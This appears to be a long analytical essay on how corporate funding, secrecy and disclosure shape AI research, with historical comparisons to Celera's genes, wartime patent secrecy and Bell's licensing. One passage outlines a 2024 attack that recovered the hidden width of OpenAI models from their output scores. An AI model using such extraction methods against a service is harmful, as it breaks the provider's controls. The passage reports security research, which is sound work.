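In November Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from its public offering and related private sales, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). By then it had committed to spend nearly $900 billion on future compute, and its annualised revenue was $81 billion. It can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep providing money.

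Some of the capital also returns to the companies that supplied it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and rent it compute, and that they and Microsoft resell Claude while competing with Anthropic. Customers' payments are still real, but if confidence in AI fell, Anthropic could lose investors and sales partners at the same time, and its suppliers might be unable to build what it had ordered.

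### How large the corporate effort is

Companies working without universities made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies and universities made five together, universities made one without companies, and other organisations made the remaining two. OpenAI made the most, with 19 models, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

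Epoch AI's staff choose the models for this count by hand, on grounds such as record results, historical importance or many citations. A university group that invents a better training method is not counted when a company uses that method in a model. The count therefore probably understates universities' share of ideas, and is a better guide to who can afford to build a leading model.

Companies also build the models that take the most compute to train. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards, whereas Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosures that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of AI compute.

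Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the construction, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined investment plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Levin and Maas used 0.4 per cent of national output as the benchmark for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. American output is now a little over $30 trillion a year, so that benchmark is about $125 billion, and the four companies plan to invest almost six times as much.

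But most of this money does not go to research. The companies also need data centres for search, advertising and cloud customers, and Amazon builds warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that even most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend about $12 billion a year on compute for training, research and internal use, a tenth of the Manhattan share. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but that includes serving its customers. The leading labs together may be approaching $125 billion a year on research, though outsiders lack the figures to check. Private investors can clearly fund AI on this scale, but it is much more doubtful that any single lab has spent this much on research alone.

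These investors can also change their minds. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and the software company Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one large data-centre operator to announce a cut within six months. If enough shareholders decided that the returns were too slow, a corporate programme could lose its funding without a vote like the one Congress needed to end the American supercollider.

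### Researchers who move to industry

The share of American AI researchers who work in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent by 2019. These figures come from a study of 42,000 researchers, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago. The study links people's publications to US Census Bureau employment and pay records, so their careers do not have to be inferred from the affiliations on papers.

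Pay explains much of industry's appeal to researchers. In 2015 dollars, pay for the top 1 per cent in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million (it is unclear from the summary whether these figures are averages or thresholds). The top academic figure rose from $301,000 to $392,000, while average academic salaries fell in real terms. Researchers began leaving universities faster around 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Young researchers drove the increase, and many of them joined old, large companies instead of start-ups.

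After moving permanently to industry, researchers published 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average and took out 530 per cent more patents. The rise in patents was from a very low base, since a move made people only 6 percentage points more likely to patent at all. The fall in papers matters more for the rest of the field, because it left outsiders with less of these researchers' work to read. It need not mean that they did less research, and some may have moved because they were tired of writing papers.

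The employment figures stop three years before ChatGPT appeared, so industry's share may well be higher now. Companies have also found another source of research labour since then.

### Buying research labour with compute

A lab that needs more programmers has to find them, outbid its rivals for them and train them, which takes months. If a model can do the same work, the lab can run more copies within minutes, as long as it has the chips. AI agents could therefore let labs replace some of a field's scarce talent with equipment, which would bring the field closer to Levin and Maas's runway.

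In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Under the generous assumptions that supervision took no time and that only staff time limited research, people would be doing 74 per cent of the work, and the company could do at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much as before. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if experiments have to wait for chips, or if Claude mostly leads tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

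Anthropic measured its own work, used its own models to rate it, and had a reason to want a high figure. Thezvi reads the prospectus that followed in October as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan. None of this shows that the figure is wrong, and the rise from under 1 per cent is so steep that a moderate bias in the ratings would not account for it unless the bias grew over the same months. But the percentage depends on how someone divides research into tasks and decides who led each one, and outsiders cannot repeat those judgements.

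OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI. This measures research input, not output, and the growth cannot last long at this rate, since a year of it would multiply use by about 4,000. Agents may be worth more in a lab with experienced managers than on their own, because the managers can supply the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test lacked.

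Research agents also use chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and has had more demand from customers than it could serve. Managers therefore have to choose between earning revenue now and possibly speeding up later research.

Labs also have to check what their agents produce. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a model could pass its flaws on to later models in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If one model writes the code, runs the experiment and rates the result, a single fault in that model could affect all three steps.

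### Whether company money narrows research

Very few people choose the direction of research at corporate labs. thezvi reports that Anthropic's founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so the investors who bought shares in November cannot outvote them on those matters. Kitcher thought that some authority of this kind could help a neglected method. The danger is that the heads of all the large labs move their people to the same method.

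In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger and colleagues compared the topics of AI papers on a large preprint server and found that their diversity had stopped growing in the preceding years. Papers with company authors were less diverse than academic papers and had more influence on later work. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other methods, ethics and uses such as health care.

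In a later study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker effect. They analysed nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. In company-funded papers, 77 per cent of citations went to ten fields, mostly within computer science. The figure was 75 per cent for papers with public or charitable funding and 72 per cent for papers that named no funder, differences too small to suggest that corporate AI research is a separate science.

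Gnewuch and colleagues also call company-funded research increasingly insular, because it cites other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average. By the same measure, though, publicly funded papers and unfunded papers are each even more insular. The study counts a paper as company-funded only if its authors disclose the funding, and it stops in 2022. It therefore misses most of the frontier labs' work, since they publish little of it at conferences.

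Neither study can show that the narrowing was a mistake. By 2020 deep learning had beaten other methods at recognising images, translating languages and playing Go, and by Kitcher's calculation most researchers should have joined it. It is harder to tell whether enough people kept working on other methods. Scaling laws may make that less likely, because a manager can estimate what another billion dollars would achieve with the current method, but nobody can make that estimate for a method that only five people have tried. In an argument about budgets, the method with a forecast has a large advantage, even over one that would eventually prove better, and neural networks would have lost such an argument in 1970.

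### Labs that bet on other methods

Some investors are funding young labs that argue, in one form or another, that larger language models alone will not lead to AGI. GeekWire, a technology news site, lists twelve of them. Together they have raised about $30 billion and are valued at about $127 billion, although almost none has a product on general sale. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun co-founded, works on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver and others from DeepMind, is pursuing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Unconventional AI wants to build a different kind of chip.

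These twelve labs are like Kitcher's few chemists who build models while everyone else takes X-rays. They are a modest hedge, since Anthropic raised more than three times as much in November as all twelve have ever raised, and Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus accounts for over half of their combined total.

The twelve labs may also be less independent of one another than their plans suggest. Most of their founders come from DeepMind, OpenAI, Stanford or the University of California, Berkeley, and Nvidia has invested in nine of the labs. People with the same training can share a false assumption, as the physicists who misread Fermi's uranium experiments did. Nvidia has a reason to favour methods that need many chips, though the labs presumably chose their methods before they chose their investors.

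GeekWire compares these labs with biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research before they can sell anything. Biotechnology investors usually release money in stages, as results come in, whereas the AI labs have received large sums at once based on their founders' reputations. GeekWire expects this to lead to disappointment. GeekWire may be right about investors, but as a way to fund research, the arrangement has something in common with the Howard Hughes appointments, which also back people over projects.

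The similarity does not extend to the returns that funders expect. Investors in young companies typically aim for ten times their money and expect most of their investments to fail. GeekWire calculated that one of the twelve would have to become worth about $1.3 trillion to make up for the rest. A founder under that pressure may not be free to spend ten years on a method that shows little at first, and may find it easier to sell the company. Inflection AI raised $1.5 billion, and in 2024 Microsoft hired its team and licensed its technology. Investors prefer the precedent of OpenAI, which spent seven years on research before releasing ChatGPT and passed $10 billion in annual revenue within three years of the release.

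## How corporate research became closed, and how its findings still spread

In its first seven years, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published much of its research, and so did the research groups at Google and Facebook, even though their competitors could read the papers. In *Why do firms publish?*, Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies of corporate publishing and found that firms do it for five reasons: to gain access to outside knowledge, to attract and keep researchers, to support their patent strategies, to build a reputation and to help sell their products.

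Academics talk more freely to people who have results of their own to share. Reviewers find mistakes at no cost to the company, and other groups extend a published method in ways the company can use. A paper can also stop a competitor from patenting the same idea.

Companies also benefit when outsiders build things that complement their products. Google released its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, in 2015, and Facebook soon followed with PyTorch, so students learned the companies' tools before the companies hired them. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument for giving away the weights of Meta's Llama models. Meta earns its money from advertising and did not sell access to models, so it lost little by releasing them, and it gained whenever outside programmers made them cheaper to run.

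### What researchers will pay to publish

The effect on recruitment is the easiest of these benefits to price, because researchers accept lower pay if they can publish. A simple comparison of salaries can hide this. Suppose a strong biologist can earn $90,000 in a job that allows publishing or $120,000 in one that doesn't, while a weaker biologist can earn $60,000 or $80,000. If the strong biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the other, the job that allows publishing seems to pay better.

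Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He studied biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had more than one offer. In the working-paper version, firms that let employees publish paid 25 per cent less on average, but this difference appeared only when he compared offers to the same person.

Stern also considered a second reason firms might allow publishing: it is a "ticket of admission" to other scientists' discoveries. That access would make the firm's researchers more productive, and the firm might share the gain with them as higher pay. If so, the difference in salaries understates how much pay researchers would give up for the freedom to publish.

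The average also hides large differences between people. *The Price of Silence*, which surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some wanted no compensation for giving up publishing. Those who saw papers mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more, so a company that bans publishing may find it hardest to hire the people it most wants.

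Nobody has repeated Stern's comparison for AI researchers, but companies acted as if these researchers valued being able to publish. For about a decade, companies recruited academics by offering higher pay and promising that they could keep publishing, according to Albergotti (2024) in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*.

### When a secret is worth more

A rough calculation shows how revenue growth can make secrecy worth more than publishing. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers who would each cost $1 million a year if it banned publishing. If Stern's 25 per cent applies to them, letting them publish saves the lab $250 million a year. Suppose also that keeping one discovery secret would raise the lab's revenue by 1 per cent for four months. At Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025, the secret would have been worth about $8 million. At the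 company's annualised revenue of $81 billion in late 2026, it would be worth $270 million, more than the year's saving on salaries.

The 1 per cent is a guess, and revenue is not profit. But the value of a secret grows with sales, and sales at the leading labs have grown much faster than any research staff could, so that value has outgrown the saving on salaries, which depends on the number of researchers.

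A lab can also keep most of the saving by withholding only its most valuable results. Anthropic told Albergotti it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Its researchers can still build a public reputation, and competitors learn little that would help them sell a better model. The head of another large AI company looked at Albergotti as if he were crazy when asked whether the company would publish its discoveries.

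Google's experience shows why executives might feel this way. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017. Google gained from the attention the paper received and from outsiders' later improvements to the design, but OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer and was the first to turn it into a hugely popular product.

Companies also have a safety reason to keep a model's weights secret. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the model's safety features and use it for fraud or worse, and the developer cannot withdraw it. It is hard to tell how much this concern influences a company that also has a commercial reason to keep the model closed.

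### From GPT-2 to Muse Glimmer

At a meeting of AI researchers in San Francisco in mid-2026, the organiser Andy Konwinski said that the frontier "closes through a series of decisions" (Heath, 2026, *The AI frontier is closing*). Companies made several of these decisions in public.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The accompanying paper described the method well enough for outsiders to copy it. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of donated computing.

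In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access to the model. Its paper still gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the sources of the training data, so a well-funded competitor could see roughly what it had to build.

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. OpenAI did publish GPT-4's test scores and some of its forecasts of the model's loss, which showed outsiders that the undisclosed method worked.

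Google became more secretive at about the same time. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also tightened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" research about generative AI. One DeepMind researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. This may well be true, because the new rules applied mainly to work that could help a competitor.

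Meta stayed open longer. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, with a long paper on how it had trained the model. It released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 without a technical report. In April 2026 it replaced Llama with Muse Spark and did not release the weights. By then Meta was spending far more on AI, and Zuckerberg's argument that it lost little by giving models away had weakened.

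But in August 2026 Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights, and Zuckerberg called on the American government to lower barriers for open models. A company can keep some models closed and release others, depending on what it expects to gain from each, so the move towards closed research may not be permanent or complete.

### Measuring the decline in disclosure

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose about their main models. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as where it got its training data or how much energy it used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. That edition was still the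 latest in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

The fall in the average exaggerates the change. For the 2025 edition the researchers replaced some of the questions and made others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time. DeepSeek got 32 points, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the average would have been about 49.

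There was probably still a real decline. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer, which stricter questions could easily explain. The clearest evidence is information that companies stopped disclosing. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on their own practices, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. When a company submitted nothing, the researchers searched for the information themselves. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it stopped writing one. Refusing to answer questions also reduces transparency, but a company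 that refuses hasn't necessarily removed anything from public view.

IBM scored 95 in the same year, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer came second. Both sell AI to other businesses, which may want to know about training data before they sign a contract, whereas most people who use a chatbot never ask. The five large American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little benefit in a high one.

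Counts of models show a similar pattern and don't depend on a changing set of questions. According to Stanford HAI, developers released open-source training code for four of the 95 notable models of 2025 and withheld training code for 80. Frontier labs have also stopped reporting how many parameters their models have. Published parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this probably reflects which developers still report them more than the size of the largest models.

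### Fewer company papers, or just more university ones

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined noticeably, as we would expect if companies were withdrawing from open research.

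Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found much the same pattern by a different method. They extracted authors' affiliations from 20,549 papers at two of these conferences and checked the doubtful cases by hand. The share of papers that companies and universities wrote together rose from about 2018, peaked in 2020 or 2021, and was lower in 2022 and 2023.

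Companies could have lost share to universities even while publishing more papers every year, because the five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. The decline in their share began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the race to sell chatbots cannot explain why it began, though it may explain why it continued.

The evidence is stronger for a decline in the most influential company research. Among each year's 100 most-cited AI publications, Stanford HAI counted 19 from industry in 2022 and six in 2024. The six seem to leave out papers that companies wrote with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 100. Citations also take time to accumulate, so the 2024 figures may change. Still, a fall this large fits the reports that companies now withhold the results others would most want to use. Researchers who moved permanently to industry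 were already publishing much less before ChatGPT.

The company papers that remain have become more informative. Coakley and colleagues checked whether each paper reported seven things that help others repeat an experiment, including its code, data and hardware. From 2014 to 2017, university papers usually reported more of these. Since 2018, papers with company authors have reported more, although across the whole period the difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance. In 2024, university papers were still more likely to share code, which may be the most useful item for anyone building on the work.

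Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish are essentially academic research, which their researchers can share in full because it no longer gives the company an advantage. If that is right, the published papers are getting better because companies now withhold commercially sensitive work, and someone who judged openness only by the quality of conference papers would wrongly conclude that companies were becoming more open.

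### Why open weights are not transparency

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a company transparent if it discloses significant information about what it does. Four models show that a developer can release open weights without being transparent, or disclose a lot while keeping the weights private.

| Model | Weights | Number of parameters | Detailed account of training | Training data |
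|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Withheld | Published | Published | Described, mostly not released |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | Released | Published | Withheld | Withheld |
| Apertus (Swiss public consortium, 2025) | Released | Published | Published | Released |

A programmer can run and adapt Llama 4 but can't learn from its weights how Meta trained it. A competitor could learn much more about how to build such a model from the GPT-3 paper, although only OpenAI and its partners could run GPT-3 itself.

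Without the training data, outsiders also can't check whether it contained the questions used to test the model. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap.

Companies with open models score higher on the transparency index on average, but mostly because IBM scored 95 points and AI21 Labs scored 66. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more widely used, averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

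### How findings still travel

Researchers who change employer take their knowledge with them. Trade-secret law can stop them from copying documents, but stopping them from remembering that a promising method failed once the model became large enough is much harder. Knowing about an unpublished failure like that could save a new employer months of work. California, home to several of the leading labs, does not enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the group that later made Muse Spark.

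Researchers who change jobs spread findings between companies much more than they spread them to the public. When a researcher leaves one closed lab for another, people at both labs may know about a method that nobody at a university has heard of.

Labs that still publish can also reveal what others have kept secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning but gave few details and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, and a paper explaining how the company had trained it with reinforcement learning. Every lab could therefore read about a working method four months after the preview, though it may not have been the one OpenAI used.

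An idea can also go unused for years before someone develops it. Albergotti gives the example of a simplified computer processor that IBM devised in 1975 and set aside because it had no business use for it. Researchers at Berkeley heard of it five years later and developed it with government money. Nearly every smartphone now uses a processor of this type.

A product can reveal information even if its maker publishes nothing. Once o1 was on sale, competitors knew that long reasoning was worth pursuing, which removed much of the risk from their own research. Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities more cheaply than training from scratch, and the copier doesn't have to discover how the original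 developer produced them.

Outsiders can occasionally recover part of a model's design. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them, and calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. If the list has 2,048 numbers, every set of scores is a combination of the same 2,048 patterns, so someone who collects enough sets can use standard algebra to work out the list's length, known as the model's width. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind used this method to find the widths of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 and 2,048, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make such attacks harder. Even a successful attack of this kind reveals only one feature of the finished model, not how the company trained it.

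### What a four-month lag means

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. In October 2025 it had estimated about three months. By these estimates, open developers do not seem to have fallen far behind since the leading American labs became more secretive.

Mozilla estimated a similar lag, about 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that compares AI models by the length of task they can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. On Mozilla's figures, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. When the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about seven hours. That gap could make a large difference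 to a customer with ten-hour tasks, but none to a customer with two-hour tasks.

Mozilla also estimates that the task length for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Two fitted curves are weak evidence for that forecast, especially since some open developers may catch up by copying closed models. Distillation and imitation are easier when there is a better model to copy, and they stop helping once the copier has caught up.

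The lag shows that a closed lab's lead in released products usually doesn't last long, but the lab's findings may still be secret after four months. Benchmarks can't show whether an open developer caught up by finding a different method, hiring someone who knew the original one, distilling the closed model or spending more on compute.

The estimate also counts only from the date a closed model becomes available. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the open developers are seven months behind the lab. Outsiders can measure the four months from public tests, but they usually have to rely on the lab's own account of the other three.

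The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to release their weights. Meta stopped with Muse Spark and resumed four months later with Muse Glimmer. Most of the other leading open models come from Chinese companies, which could also choose secrecy as their sales grow. If they stopped releasing weights, the measured lag would grow even if they knew just as much as before.

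## What secrecy does to the pace of progress

Open developers are only about four months behind the closed labs, but they may spend those months repeating work a lab has already done, which slows the whole field down. But investors may have paid for the original work because they expected the lab to keep it secret. Whether secrecy speeds up or slows down AI progress depends on how much effort it wastes and how much money it brings in.

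### Four labs and 400 ideas

Suppose there are 400 plausible ways to improve a training method, and four labs can each test 100 of them. If the labs share their plans and results, they can each take a different hundred and cover all 400. If they work in secret and choose at random, each lab has a 75 per cent chance of missing a given idea, and the chance that all four miss it is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. Together they cover about 273 ideas, and the other 127 or so tests repeat another lab's work.

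| Tests per lab | Ideas covered with sharing | Ideas covered in secret, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 91 |
| 50 | 200 | 166 |
| 100 | 400 | 273 |
| 200 | 400 | 375 |

Secrecy leads to little duplicated work when labs choose ideas at random and can test only a small share of them. If four labs each tested 100 of 4,000 ideas this way, they would cover about 385 different ones. But real labs start with whatever looks most promising, and many of their researchers trained in the same places, so they are likely to choose many of the same ideas. If all four ranked the ideas in the same order and each tested its top 100, they would cover only 100 between them.

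Some repetition is useful, because a good idea can fail a test through a bug or bad luck. Suppose only one of the 400 ideas works, and a test of it misses the effect 30 per cent of the time. Labs that share and test every idea once have a 70 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 54 per cent for labs that work in secret. With perfect tests the figures would be 100 and 68 per cent, so unreliable tests roughly halve the advantage of sharing.

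Secrecy also blocks spillovers, the benefits that one group's research gives to others who did not pay for it. This matters most when discoveries build on each other. Suppose a better model needs three separate discoveries, and each of the four labs has an independent 50 per cent chance of making each one. If the labs keep their results secret, a lab has to make all three discoveries itself. Each lab has a one in eight chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 41 per cent. If they share their results, only one lab needs to make each discovery, and the chance that the field gets all three rises to 82 per cent.

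The labs would struggle to sell each other their secret findings, because a buyer cannot judge a finding without learning it, and after learning it has little reason to pay.

### The money that secrecy brings in

These calculations assume that a lab will pay for its tests whether or not it can keep the results. However, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) cites the economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) for the concern that firms in a competitive market may do too little research, because ideas are public goods, which others can use without paying for them. Patents and secrecy let a firm keep more of the benefit of its research, which gives it a reason to do more.

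In the example, labs that keep their results secret cover 273 ideas between them, so labs that share would need to run at least 69 tests each to do better. If the fear of being copied made each lab run 50 tests instead of 100, sharing would cover only 200 ideas, and the field would be better off with secrecy. The break-even point is a cut in testing of a little under a third, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. With 4,000 ideas to choose from, sharing would lose its advantage if it cut testing by 4 per cent. If all the labs ranked the ideas in the same order, sharing would be better unless it cut testing by more than 75 per cent.

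According to Anthropic's accounts, its customers paid almost seven times what it spent on compute to serve them in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had released Claude's weights, any cloud company could have sold the same model, and competition would have pushed the price down towards the cost of running it. Anthropic would have lost much of the income that helps pay for its research.

But most of that income depends on withholding the weights, while most of the duplicated work comes from withholding methods and failures. A lab could publish its methods and keep the weights private, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The lab would still lose something, because a rival that avoids its dead ends can release a competing model sooner. Even so, publishing failures would probably save the field a lot of work for each dollar it cost the lab.

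### Genes that belonged to Celera

Williams measured the effect of restricting knowledge by comparing human genes. The public Human Genome Project released everything it sequenced, but its private competitor, Celera, restricted the use of genes it sequenced first. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to the data, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on a gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes.

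Celera's restrictions applied for a time to 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the study. By 2009 researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each of these genes affects the body, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. The comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical interest, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease.

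Williams therefore followed the same genes over time, and found that researchers published more about them as soon as they entered the public domain. She also compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict its release year, so the two groups should have been equally promising. Annual publications on the later group soon caught up, but the total knowledge about those genes stayed behind. The data were consistent with the extra year of restrictions causing a permanent loss of one year of research. Across her methods, Williams estimates the loss of research and products at 20 to 30 per cent.

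Researchers lost this much even though they could see the data and knew that the restrictions would soon end. Outsiders cannot see an AI lab's unpublished method and don't know when they will be able to, so the loss in AI could be larger. It could also be smaller, because a competitor that works out the method independently can use it without a licence.

Celera may also have sped up the sequencing. After the company announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera. The restrictions affected only 6 per cent of genes, but an earlier finish helped research on all of them. Williams accepts that the hope of owning the data may have drawn Celera into the race, and that the race may have done more good than the restrictions did harm. She suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera could have provided the same incentive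 while leaving the genes free to use.

### Secret patents, cheaper mice and Bell's inventions

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. An inventor who disclosed one of them risked two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy, comparing the secret patents with non-secret ones from the same year and technical field.

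Among companies outside the government's main war research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from inventions made three or four years after the original, and then it faded. Gross infers that the field lost a generation of follow-on inventions but did not lose the ideas permanently.

He found no detectable effect for companies inside the war research programme. They could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may be why their work still led to further inventions. A big AI lab has a similar advantage, since hundreds of colleagues can build on a result that outsiders never see. Secrecy may therefore slow a field less when a few large labs do most of the research than when many small ones do.

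The secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Firms that received many of them moved their patenting into other fields. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small firms and those without government research contracts. Secrecy kept products off the market too. About 10 per cent of the new chemical terms in ordinary wartime patents appeared in the catalogues of the chemical company DuPont, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946.

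The orders imposed secrecy on these firms, which could seldom profit from it because their patents were delayed and they generally couldn't sell the inventions. An AI lab can sell access to a model while keeping the method secret. The wartime evidence therefore shows the harm secrecy does without the revenue that might offset it.

Researchers have used a change in access to laboratory mice to test whether openness reduces the supply of new inventions. DuPont held rights over certain genetically engineered mice, and academics had to buy expensive licences to use them and report on their research to the company every year. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health negotiated easier terms. Academics then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association.

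*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) found that the change brought in new researchers and led to a wider variety of research. An earlier version of the study, which Williams cites, found that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40 per cent relative to papers on other mice. Scientists also kept creating new engineered mice at the same rate or faster.

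Aghion (2016) calls the usual argument for restrictions the "appropriability view" in his lecture slides, *Économie de la science*. On this view, a line of research earns money only when somebody completes its applied stage, so weaker rights at that stage should discourage the basic research too. The mice are evidence against this view, at least for academic science. But university scientists have salaries and grants, and most of them probably did not depend on licence fees to make more mice. A company that funds its research by selling the results has more to lose from openness.

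In 1956 the Bell telephone company settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties, including many unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions based on Bell's patents with those based on similar patents from other companies. The settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, which Watzinger and colleagues put at 17 per cent in a 2017 version of the study. Most of the increase came from young and small companies.

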